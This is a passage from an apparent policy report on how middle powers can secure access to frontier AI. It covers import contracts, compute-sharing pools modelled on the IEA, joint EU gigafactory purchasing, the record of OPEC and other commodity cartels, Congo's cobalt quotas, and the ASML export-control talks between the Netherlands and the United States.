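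POSCO is an unusually favourable precedent. Japanese steelmakers supplied much of its technology, and a good mill stayed competitive for decades, whereas a model that matched its rivals last year is now a year behind. Many other countries tried to build a steel industry and failed. Nigeria began its Ajaokuta steelworks in 1979, spent billions of dollars and has got almost no steel from it. The argument for a fallback is sounder, because a fallback only has to be better than what a country would otherwise have during a cut-off, which at present is a free model about three months behind the best ones.

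Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that governments should buy frontier AI under several long-term contracts. Which contracts they need depends on what they fear:

- **Price rises.** A supplier charges more each year or quietly offers a weaker model. The remedy is software that lets a customer change suppliers.
- **Shortage.** A supplier gives its limited computing power to customers it prefers. The remedy is to buy from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf and Norway, and to have some at home.
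- **Cut-off.** A government orders its companies to stop. Nothing fully protects against this, but a country can run its most sensitive work on secure domestic machines and keep a weaker developer, such as Mistral, as a shared European fallback.

Leicht fears that a national champion will do more harm if it never quite fails than if it collapses. Ministers who have paid for a domestic model will keep waiting for it, and may make their own offices use it. The French state already has its civil servants use French-made video-call software, and Leicht says they struggle with it for five minutes and then switch to the phone.

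His plan has a weakness too, because contracts with several American companies protect a buyer much better from one company's decisions than from Washington's. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, because Anthropic had no choice.

Chatham House offers four pathways. A country can *specialise* in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, and block foreign takeovers of important firms. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House counts as a major strategic loss. A country can also *align* with one superpower, as the Emirates did, and get good terms while the relationship lasts. It can *share* costs and bargaining with other states, or it can *hedge* by mixing suppliers, as Japan and Singapore do. Hedging takes skilled staff and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

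Which of these makes sense depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) builds four scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress and the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
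| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody can copy, and Washington restricts who may use them. A middle power then needs something the United States would be very unwilling to lose. If cheap models instead stay nearly as good as the best ones, any country can get them, and the countries that benefit most are those whose firms and hospitals adopt them quickly. In that case, a national model would be largely a waste of money.

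Governments could watch for evidence that favours one strategy over another.

| Strategy | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Full domestic stack | A cut-off of allies lasting years, and competitive chips made without American tools |
| Modest domestic fallback | Developers stop publishing weights, or testers find a hidden backdoor in a published model |
| Several import contracts | Suppliers keep serving customers abroad through a political dispute, while the frontier premium grows |
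| Specialise | Washington gives better access to states that make scarce inputs |
| Align | The Emirates keep getting chips after a serious disagreement with Washington |
| Share | Joint projects open on time and members go on paying |
| Hedge | Ministries can change suppliers within days at a small loss of quality |

The value of having the best model depends on the job. A tax office that sorts letters can use a free model, but a national cyber-defence agency must not fall six months behind its attackers, so it needs guaranteed access to the best systems. Progress is fast in late 2026, and the faster it is, the larger the gap in ability that a three-month lag represents. The evidence therefore supports import contracts for the small share of work where the best model matters and open models for the rest. The case for a fallback laboratory depends on how long Chinese companies keep giving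 their models away.

### How oil importers learned to share

A buyers' pool tries to soften a shortage, whereas a producers' cartel holds back supply to raise the price. Each member of a pool gains by hoarding, much as each member of a cartel gains by quietly selling more than its quota. During the 1973 oil embargo, the British prime minister, Edward Heath, asked BP and Shell to supply Britain in full and let other countries bear the cuts, but both companies refused.

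In November 1974, 16 importing countries signed the agreement that set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). It initially required members to hold 60 days of stocks, compared with 90 today. If the group lost at least 7% of its normal supply, every member would cut its consumption by 7%, draw on its stocks in proportion to its obligation and share what was left. If the loss reached 12%, members would cut consumption by 10%.

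Suppose three members each use 100 barrels a day, and an embargo cuts one member's supply by 30. The group has lost 10% of its supply. Each country cuts consumption to 93 barrels and takes 3 from its stocks, so each needs 90 from the market. The embargoed country has only 70, so the other two send it 10 barrels each, and all three end up equally short.

Sharing would begin automatically unless a large majority of votes stopped it, so nervous governments could not stall it. Yet the full system has never operated. In 1979 the Iranian revolution cut supply by less than the threshold, but oil prices more than doubled as companies and governments rushed to stockpile. Sweden asked the agency to start sharing, and the agency refused. Members have since relied on releasing stocks together, as they did in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022.

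Countries could share computing power in a similar way. Suppose six countries each run 50,000 chips and promise 15% of their capacity to any member that loses its own. If one lost its chips, the other five could lend it the equivalent of 37,500. They could free up this capacity by pausing research jobs that can wait a month, so they would not need to keep machines idle. This is cheaper than stockpiling chips, which would lose value in a warehouse.

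The scheme would work when one country loses access and the others do not, as happened to the Netherlands in 1973. But Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everybody at once. The IEA responds to a general shortage by releasing oil stocks, and as Leicht points out, nobody can stockpile AI capability. The pool would therefore need a model that all members already held and had tested, along with the chips to run it.

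### Joint purchasing, shared training and portable workloads

The gigafactory tender is the largest attempt at joint purchasing so far. Eighteen member states signed an agreement to buy jointly with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Private companies are to build the sites, and the public buyers, rather than paying for construction, promise in advance to purchase computing time once the machines run. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's promise cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and that the participating states must at least match it. That leaves other customers to pay for up to two-thirds of the equipment.

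Those customers may include American cloud companies, whose services inside the sites "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future sees a contradiction, since the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable are largely the ones Europe wants to depend on less. The chips will also be mostly American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them (*EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*).

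Joint buying gives Europe little power over the price. Even if the whole €30 billion went to Nvidia over three years, it would add about 2.5% to the company's current annual revenue. But joint buying can stop European governments from outbidding one another, as it did for Covid vaccines, though the EU got its doses later than Israel.

Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to go further and commit a fixed share of their public purchasing to one another's AI suppliers, starting with fields such as telecommunications and defence. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 0.5% would be €10 billion, as much as all the public money for the gigafactories. Governments have already budgeted for this spending, so they would not need a new tax. Suppliers could borrow against signed contracts, much as Airbus could borrow against early aircraft orders. World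 Trade Organization rules limit such preferences, though Brookings thinks the security exceptions could allow them.

Sharing the cost of training is attractive because any number of countries can use the same weights. In the cost example above, three countries with equal budgets that trained one model together would be six months closer to the frontier than any of them would be alone, and nine countries would be a year closer. This gain would come only once, and the group would then fall behind at the same pace as a single country unless its budget kept tripling.

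Current budgets are too small for the frontier, even combined. South Korea's frontier fund, Japan's maximum support for Noetra and the EU's €10 billion total about $21 billion over several years. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. Brookings therefore wants the group to concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as how capable it is. It still expects this to cost several hundred billion dollars.

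Companies such as Honda can also help train a shared model without handing over their industrial data. In federated training, each factory improves a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a coordinator averages into the shared model. These changes can still reveal something about the data, so rival companies would want extra protection. The method is also slower than training in one place, which is a disadvantage in competing with China, where about 2 million industrial robots are at work.

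Portable workloads need the least agreement among countries. A ministry can write software that works with any of several models, keep its own test questions and records, and practise switching models once a year. Most of the cost is in testing each new model on real tasks, which ten countries with the same standards could divide among them. If ministries had done this before June 2026, they could have moved to another model the same day, though not to an equally good one.

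### Disputes over site, cost and control

Europe's joint industrial projects include a famous success, Airbus, and a clear failure, Gaia-X. Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet, aircraft to deliver and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a Franco-German project to create a European cloud, was an association that wrote standards. It had little money, and nobody in it was responsible for delivering a product. Brookings concludes that a pool should begin with one funded project and suggests Noetra.

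Canada and Germany have started with a company as well. The two governments announced a technology alliance in February 2026, and that spring Canada's Cohere agreed to take over Germany's Aleph Alpha, with about $600 million from Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. In a merged company, one management decides what to build and the investors bear the losses, whereas treaties leave those questions open. But Germany no longer has a national champion, and the Canadian company could later move or be sold, as DeepMind was. The merged company still has to buy its chips from abroad.

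Every government wants the data centre in its own country. EuroHPC expects the seven gigafactories to stand in at least seven member states (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Spreading the sites out makes it easier for governments to agree, but it splits 600,000 chips into groups of about 75,000 to 100,000, and a single large training run works best when the chips are close together. The countries behind the ITER fusion reactor argued for about two years over whether to build it in France or Japan. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for a fifth of the research posts, though it paid only a tenth of the cost. If AI partners took as long, the newest model in the example above would cost nine times as much by the time they agreed.

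Cost has already delayed the gigafactories. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none. The Commission then moved the deadline for one of the two parts of the tender to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish approving their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and another €4 billion depends on a budget that the member states have not yet agreed. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid, said in Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* that the latest delay did not look very professional and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork.

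Control is harder still, because one partner might want to use a shared model for weapons while another might want to license it to an American company. Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to what they contribute, requiring a supermajority for large decisions so that no country has a veto, and letting members keep working with American and Chinese firms as long as they do not hand over shared assets. Washington may object to any of this. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, against joining "duplicative initiatives".

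A member that stops paying into a shared pool can keep its copy of the weights, but the other members can refuse to give it the next version. A similar threat kept oil companies to their research promises in Norway. The pool's threat works only while it keeps producing models that its members want.

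## Why most producer cartels failed and OPEC lasted

Five oil exporters founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960. After the oil price quadrupled in 1973–74, exporters of copper and bauxite tried to copy it, and tin exporters already had an agreement. None of these three groups kept its price high for long. Any group of states that held back chipmaking machines, memory chips or other AI inputs would face the same obstacles they did.

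### Shares, cheating and punishment

A cartel has to divide a smaller output among its members, notice when one of them sells more than its share, punish that member, and stop outsiders from filling the gap. Some have been ingenious about the middle two tasks. In the early 1990s the companies that made most of the world's citric acid, a food additive, told one another their sales every month. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had sold less, as Levenstein and Suslow (2006) describe in *What Determines Cartel Success?*

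Cheating pays immediately and the punishment comes later, so a member's honesty depends on how much it values the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Suppose n equal members share a yearly profit P, so that an honest member gets P/n every year. A cheat who slightly undercuts the others can take all of P for one year, but the cartel then collapses for good and competition drives everyone's profit to zero. With a discount factor d, an income of P/n a year forever is worth (P/n) ÷ (1 − d). Honesty pays if that is at least P, which simplifies to:

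d ≥ 1 − 1/n

If three cartel members share $12 billion a year, a member that keeps to the agreement gets $4 billion annually, while one that cheats gets $12 billion once and nothing afterward. The two are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.67, or an interest rate of 50%, so a three-member cartel can hold even if its members are quite impatient. Ten members get only $1.2 billion each and need a discount factor of at least 0.9, or an interest rate of no more than 11%.

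Governments can be much less patient than interest rates suggest. A leader who can borrow at 5% but has only an 80% chance of being in office next year has a discount factor of about 0.76, which is just high enough to sustain a cartel of four but too low for a cartel of five. Evidence from private cartels fits this. In later research on cartels that American and European authorities had prosecuted, Levenstein and Suslow found that market interest rates hardly affected stability, but members' financial weakness was an important cause of breakup.

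The formula exaggerates the temptation to cheat in one respect, because no oil exporter could supply the whole market. A country needs idle wells both to gain much by cheating and to punish others by flooding the market.

### Supply from outside the cartel

Even a cartel of honest members loses money if outsiders replace what it withholds. The size of this problem depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. The elasticity of demand for the cartel's own output is:

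(market elasticity + outsiders' share × outsiders' supply elasticity) ÷ cartel's share

Suppose the world buys 100 barrels a day, 40 of them from the cartel, and the price rises by 1%. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, customers buy 0.3 barrels less. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, producers outside the cartel raise their output of 60 barrels by 0.12. The cartel therefore loses 0.42 of its 40 barrels, or 1.05%. If the outsiders' supply elasticity is 1.0, they add 0.6 barrels and the cartel loses 0.9, or 2.25%.

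When this figure is above 1, a cartel that cuts output loses revenue. The table shows the effect of a 10% cut, assuming a market elasticity of 0.3 throughout.

| Cartel's share | Outsiders' supply elasticity | Elasticity the cartel faces | Change in price | Change in cartel's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 1.05 | +11% | About 0 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 2.25 | +5% | −6% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1.47 | +7% | −3% |
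| 75% | 0.2 | 0.47 | +25% | +13% |

A producer that pumps less also spends less and can sell the oil later, so revenue alone does not determine whether a cut is worthwhile. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, a 10% cut in output saves costs equal to 1.4% of revenue. Including that saving turns the first row into a small gain, but the second is still a clear loss.

The first two rows could describe the same cartel ten years apart. At first, producers outside the cartel can only pump more from their existing wells. If the price stays high, they drill new ones, and customers buy smaller cars or insulate their houses. A cartel can therefore look successful for several years while its high price creates the competition that will end it.

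### The record of past cartels

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies covering hundreds of cartels, most of them among private companies. The average lifetime ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies. Many cartels broke up within a year, while a few lasted for decades. The longest average came from Japanese export cartels that had their government's active support. De Beers' diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

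Cheating was a less common cause of failure than economists had expected. Detailed histories of 19 industries cover 50 separate cartel episodes. Entry by outsiders ended just over a third of them, disputes over shares and terms about a quarter, and war or legal action another quarter. Secret cheating ended only three. Cheating accounts for more failures in some broader surveys, but these tend to count open disagreement over shares in the same category. The distinction matters because better monitoring can expose secret cheating but does little about a member that openly demands a larger quota.

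This record is an imperfect guide to cartels run by governments. Many of the cases are in it because prosecutors caught the companies involved, and Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels such as OPEC because governments want more than profit and have other ways to enforce a deal. Governments can also meet openly, without fear of an antitrust case. But states, like companies, cannot prevent outsiders from opening mines abroad.

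### The 1970s argument over another OPEC

In 1973 the economist C. Fred Bergsten warned in *Foreign Policy* that developing countries could form cartels for other raw materials as they had for oil. A few such countries dominated exports of copper, tin, bauxite and natural rubber. The political scientist Stephen Krasner replied the following year in "Oil Is the Exception", arguing that oil was especially suited to an international cartel.

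The formulas suggest why Krasner might be right. Motorists and power stations would have needed years to replace oil, and new fields took a long time to develop. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had savings to live on if their sales fell, so they could wait for the benefits. Zambia, by contrast, got nearly all of its export income from copper. The Arab exporters also had a political reason to act together during the 1973 war with Israel.

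Bergsten's warning looked plausible at first. Morocco, the leading exporter of the phosphate rock used in fertiliser, tripled its price to $42 a tonne in January 1974 without a cartel. But farmers bought less, producers elsewhere sold more, and by 1976 the price had fallen to about half its peak.

### Copper, bauxite and tin

Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) formed a council of copper exporters, known by its French initials as CIPEC, in 1967. They mined about 30% of the world's copper. After the price fell by more than half in 1974, they agreed to cut exports by 10% and then by 15%. The price stayed low, and they gave up the cuts in 1976.

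A group of about that size loses money from a cut even if outsiders barely respond, as the third row of the table shows. Outside suppliers of copper could respond, because they included mines in the United States and Canada and scrap dealers everywhere. Members also disagreed about the aim. Chile's military government needed foreign currency and wanted to mine more copper.

CIPEC formally existed long after its export cuts ended. Levenstein and Suslow reproduce a list that includes a copper cartel, almost certainly CIPEC, that began in 1968 and lasted 19 years. CIPEC restricted exports for less than two of those years, so judging cartels by how long they lasted overstates what some of them achieved.

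Bauxite looked more promising because the members of the International Bauxite Association, founded in 1974, mined most of the world's supply. That year Jamaica tied a new tax on its bauxite to the price of finished aluminium, and its income from the ore rose from about $25 million a year to more than $150 million. But the association never agreed on a common tax or on limits on output. Australia, already the largest producer, wanted to expand production, and the aluminium companies shifted their purchases there and to Guinea and Brazil.

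Jamaica's output fell by more than half over the next decade, and it eventually lowered the tax to win business back. The tax was not clearly a mistake, because if income per tonne rose sixfold and output fell by 60%, the government would still collect more than twice as much as before. The harm fell on the miners who lost their jobs. Jamaica's case supports Bergsten's view that producers could get more, but not that they could do so by acting together.

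The tin agreement lasted longest and ended worst. From 1956 a council of producing and consuming countries limited exports and ran a buffer stock, whose manager bought tin when the price fell towards an agreed floor and sold when the price was high. By the early 1980s the floor was too high. Brazil, which was not a member, was rapidly increasing its output, and drinks companies were switching to aluminium cans. The manager kept buying with borrowed money until it ran out on 24 October 1985.

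The London Metal Exchange suspended tin trading for more than three years, and the price fell by more than half. The council owed banks and brokers about £900 million. Its member governments refused to pay, and British courts ruled that they did not have to, though they later offered about £180 million to settle. Because the council operated a buffer stock, a disagreement about the price had left it with a debt it could not postpone.

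### Whether OPEC is a cartel at all

OPEC set no production quotas until 1982. Jeff Colgan (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that the quotas have made little or no difference to how much its members pump. Colgan, a political scientist, ran four tests:

- **Joining.** Members' output grew at almost the same rate in the five years after they joined as in the five years before.
- **Cheating.** From 1982 to 2009 the group produced more than its combined quota in 96% of months. The nine main members exceeded theirs by 10% on average, an excess larger than Libya's entire output in 2009.
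- **Response.** Changes in the group's quotas explained at most 1.8% of the month-to-month changes in its output.
- **Depletion.** OPEC members pumped a smaller share of their reserves each year than other producers, by about 4 percentage points. After Colgan allowed for reserves per person, investment risk and other factors, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

Colgan concluded that OPEC "sets easy goals and fails to meet even those". He argued that its real value to members is political, because a reputation for controlling the oil price brings prestige. Countries in OPEC host more foreign ambassadors than similar countries outside it. He accepted that OPEC had a large effect in 1973, when its members raised the official price of their oil from $2.90 to $11.65 a barrel, and that Saudi Arabia probably has some market power by itself.

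The cheating test is weaker than the 96% figure makes it look, because a country can exceed its quota and still hold back oil. If a country could pump 5 million barrels a day, has a quota of 4 million and pumps 4.4 million, it exceeds its quota by 10% but still withholds 0.6 million barrels a day. Colgan recognised this problem and put most weight on the depletion test, which compares members with non-members.

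The depletion test is also very uncertain. The margin of error around the 0.7-point gap runs from about 2.7 points below other producers to 1.2 points above them. The world pumped only about 2% of its proven reserves in 2010, so a true gap of even one point would mean a great deal of withheld oil. Colgan calculated that the shortfall outside Saudi Arabia, if all of it were deliberate, would amount to 2% of the world market, and thought this too little to matter. With the elasticities in the table's first row, withholding that much oil would raise the price by about 5%, and by more in the short run.

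Michael Levi, an energy specialist, criticised a draft of the paper in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, a blog post for the Council on Foreign Relations. He noted how little experts agreed on whether OPEC restrains output effectively. In a reply that Levi published as *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan restated the claim, saying that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel, which is easier to defend than saying that OPEC has no effect. In *Competition in Global Oil Markets*, a literature review published by an energy-security advocacy group, Morriss concluded that the oil market is not free and that OPEC's members have restricted output for decades.

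The strongest evidence against Colgan comes from individual oilfields. The economists John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker examined 13,248 fields from 1970 to 2014, according to Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect*. In a competitive market, producers would use the cheapest oil first. Instead, expensive fields elsewhere ran while cheap ones in the Gulf stayed partly idle, which suggests that Gulf producers deliberately held back output. The published study put the waste due to market power at between $105 billion and $163 billion.

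Both findings can be right if most of the restraint comes from Saudi Arabia and its closest neighbours rather than from OPEC's quotas. The 1980s fit that reading. To defend the price, Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985, while other members exceeded their quotas and North Sea producers expanded. Saudi Arabia then gave up and raised output, and by the summer of 1986 the price had fallen to around $10 a barrel, less than half its level a year earlier.

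The oil production cuts of 2020 are hard to explain without some cooperation. OPEC has coordinated with Russia and other exporters since late 2016, in a group known as OPEC+. When the pandemic reduced demand in April 2020, the group agreed to withhold 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply, and made most of those cuts. Low prices and full storage tanks would have forced some of them anyway.

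### Why OPEC outlasted the others

OPEC had a geological advantage that copper and bauxite exporters lacked. Its members hold 81% of the world's known oil reserves, most of them cheap to produce, according to Brookings' *Long live the price maker*. When high prices brought in rivals from Alaska and the North Sea in the 1980s, OPEC's market share shrank, but its members could survive a price that bankrupted some of the newcomers. OPEC tried to use this advantage again in November 2014, when it refused to cut output as the price fell. *The Death of OPEC?* (2017) describes this as a Saudi bet that American shale producers could not cope with cheap oil. Many of them went bankrupt, but the survivors cut their costs, and American output soon reached new records.

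OPEC also requires less of its members than the tin council did. It has no common stock to finance and no debts that it might be unable to repay if prices fell. Iran, Libya and Venezuela are exempt from targets, and a country that exceeds its quota rarely faces a penalty. A member that stays in keeps its diplomatic standing and gives up little oil. These loose terms are why OPEC has survived so many quarrels, so its survival is weak evidence of power over the price.

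The arrangement suits a country less once it has built wells that its quota forbids it to use.

### The UAE's exit and the quarrel over capacity

The United Arab Emirates announced on 28 April 2026 that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. *UAE's exit rattles OPEC's grip on the oil market*, by Flowers, Gelder and colleagues, calls this the biggest schism since OPEC's founding. The Emirates had joined in 1967 and held about 14% of the group's capacity.

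The United Arab Emirates had disputed its quota for years. Quotas depend on a baseline, an agreed figure for what each country can produce, and in 2021 the Emirates held up a deal until the others raised its baseline from 3.17 to 3.5 million barrels a day. By 2026 it could pump 4.85 million, but its quota was 3.4 million, so about 30% of its capacity was idle, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. It had also fallen out with Saudi Arabia over regional politics, including Yemen and Sudan.

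By a rough calculation, the Emirates had a strong incentive to leave. At $70 a barrel and a cost of $10, its quota was worth $204 million a day. An extra 1.45 million barrels a day would add about 1.5% to world supply, and with the elasticities in the table's first row the price would fall to just under $68. The Emirates would then earn about $279 million a day at full capacity, over a third more. Leaving would reduce its earnings only if the price fell below $52. Saudi Arabia could push the price that low by starting a price war, but it would suffer badly itself, and Flowers and colleagues note that the Emirates can balance its budget at a lower oil price than most of its peers.

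Future oil sales also came to matter less. Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, told Axios (*UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*) that with oil demand nearing a peak, waiting inside a quota system "starts to look like leaving money on the table". In the first formula, the expected decline in demand lowers the discount factor, because a barrel saved for 2045 may go unsold.

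The Emirates' exit barely moved the oil market because the war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the country could not export even its old quota. Its output had fallen to 1.9 million barrels a day in March. The effects should come once the strait is open and exports recover. If a cartel with 40% of the market loses a member with 14% of its output, the elasticity of demand for the cartel's oil rises from 1.05 to about 1.25. A 10% production cut that used to leave revenue about unchanged would then reduce the remaining members' revenue by about 2%.

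Quota compliance was already weak before the war. In February 2026 the nine members with targets pumped 24.3 million barrels a day, 4% above their March targets, according to Halabi, Itayim and Calik at the price-reporting agency Argus. Saudi Arabia, the supposed enforcer, accounted for most of the excess. In March, with Gulf oil trapped and buyers desperate, Kazakhstan exceeded its target by 22%.

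OPEC+ hired outside consultants to measure what each member could produce, in order to settle the argument over baselines and help set output targets for 2027. At an online meeting on 29 November, the group failed to agree on the results (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). Iraq said the consultants' estimate of its capacity, 4.9 million barrels a day, was too low, and Kazakhstan objected to its own figure. Delegates said that current targets would continue for the first quarter of 2027, but the group broke with its usual practice and published no quotas for the new year.

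Iraq wants a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day (The National, *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership*, 2026). That is a million more than consultants think it can pump. The demand makes sense if Iraq expects to expand its capacity or to bargain down to a lower quota. Reuters reported the next day that Baghdad was leaning towards suspending its membership (Al-Monitor, *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute*, 2026). The oil ministry denied this on 1 December (EconoTimes, *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota*, 2026).

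Measuring capacity gave members something new to bargain over, although it was meant to replace bargaining with facts. It also encourages wasteful investment, because a country that expects a quota in proportion to its capacity has a reason to drill wells it will then leave idle. The more it spends on those wells, the more it resents the quota.

OPEC+ is now due to decide on production capacity by 6 June 2027. Leon said in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) that the group had "bought time rather than resolved its problems". Quotas do not restrain members that cannot produce enough to reach them, and he expected the group to enter 2027 pumping 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allow while still oversupplying the market.

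### Congo's cobalt quotas

Congo supplies about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, a battery metal, so it can restrict exports without persuading any other government. In the fourth row of the table, a producer in that position raises its revenue by 13% with a 10% cut. Congo went much further, stopping exports altogether in February 2025 and later replacing the ban with quotas that capped 2026 exports at 96,600 tonnes (Ncube, 2026, *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*).

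The policy worked at first. The cobalt price more than doubled during 2025, and in April 2026 Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026) reported that the presidency expected large tax revenues that year, despite pressure from Chinese mining companies. But Congo exported only 41,100 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 59% less than in the same months of 2024, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). To match its export earnings from the first half of 2024, it would have needed a price about 2.4 times as high.

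The rules also worked against the aim. The regulator announced that it would take back any quota exporters had not used by 30 June and assign it to a state-controlled reserve (Mining Weekly, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026). Exporters rushed to ship before the deadline, and almost half of the second quarter's exports left in June. Buyers in China, facing weak demand and expecting more cargoes, could hold out for lower prices.

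On 30 November Congo suspended cobalt exports again, with no end date. The regulator blamed a persistent fall in prices, weaker consumption and rising stocks, according to Voltgrid News' *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply* (2026). Congo's share of supply had not protected it because its customers had alternatives. Carmakers can use batteries that contain no cobalt, and some of Indonesia's new nickel plants also produce cobalt.

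Cutting production is also harder for Congo than for Saudi Arabia. An idle oil well leaves the oil in the ground, but most Congolese cobalt comes out of the same rock as copper, and Ncube reports that the quotas have pushed miners towards copper. As long as copper is worth mining, the cobalt comes up with it, so an export ban fills warehouses without stopping production. Buyers know that the stock will be for sale when the ban ends, which gives them a reason to wait.

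## Whether control of a scarce input gives a middle power leverage

Congo could not keep the cobalt price up because carmakers had other batteries to choose from. AI developers have fewer alternatives. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of the memory in leading AI chips comes from South Korea. Analysts call an input a chokepoint when few suppliers make it and buyers cannot quickly replace it. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has suggested an "ASML strategy" of controlling such chokepoints. A country that controlled one might be able to refuse American demands or bargain for access to the best AI models.

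### The inputs middle powers hold

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. ASML's DUV immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to the 7 nm generation. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and make more advanced chips. To produce that light, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to about 220,000°C. Because air and glass absorb the light, mirrors have to guide it through a vacuum. These details come from Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a May 2026 post on the blog Features and Targets.

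| Input | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Five years or more |
| DUV immersion machines | ASML; Nikon (Japan) is the only rival | ASML has most of the market | Two to five years |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | As long as the machines |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80% in late 2025 | Two to four years |
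| Light-sensitive coatings for EUV | Several Japanese companies | About 90% | One to three years |
| Machines that apply the coatings | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% | Three to five years |

The replacement times are estimates and could easily be wrong by a year or two. China has tried hardest to replace ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype EUV machine by early that year, but that the machine had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for one in 2028.

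Market share is only part of what makes an input a chokepoint. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds switching costs, stocks and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new factories. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running on stocks, shipments that Japan still approved and supplies from elsewhere. By 2020 South Korea had cut its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches chips, by more than 80%. Stanford FSI warns that this kind of leverage may work only once, because buyers then diversify.

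Some chokepoints are also hard to use against a particular country. Zeiss sells its EUV mirrors to ASML, so a German export ban would hurt a Dutch company before it hurt anyone in the United States.

### The Dutch talks with Washington, 2022–24

The best direct evidence on leverage comes from Dylan's interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in talks over ASML's sales to China. Washington had already got the Dutch to block EUV sales in 2019, and it also wanted to keep DUV immersion machines away from Chinese chipmakers. Dylan chose ASML because it is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could have, so if it gave the Dutch little leverage, weaker chokepoints are unlikely to do better. Dylan coded the interviews for what the officials saw as sources of Dutch leverage and for why the United States had held back from harsher measures.

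| Date | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both | Reached an unpublished deal on ASML's DUV immersion machines |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Announced licence requirements for the three most precise models |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Let ASML keep shipping them to China until January 2024 |
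| October 2023 | United States | Claimed control over less precise models bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revoked licences for some of the most precise models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Imposed its own controls on the less precise models, which replaced the American ones |
| December 2024 | United States | Extended its controls to ASML machines shipped from third countries |

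American export controls normally cover a foreign-made product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 the United States set that share at zero for these machines, so a single American part was enough to bring one under the controls.

The Dutch seem at first to have had some leverage. The interviews suggest they would not have imposed the controls on that timetable without American pressure, so Dutch and American interests conflicted. Washington restricted its own companies first, which Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called a "down payment" to win over allies. ASML also gained time to sell. It reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

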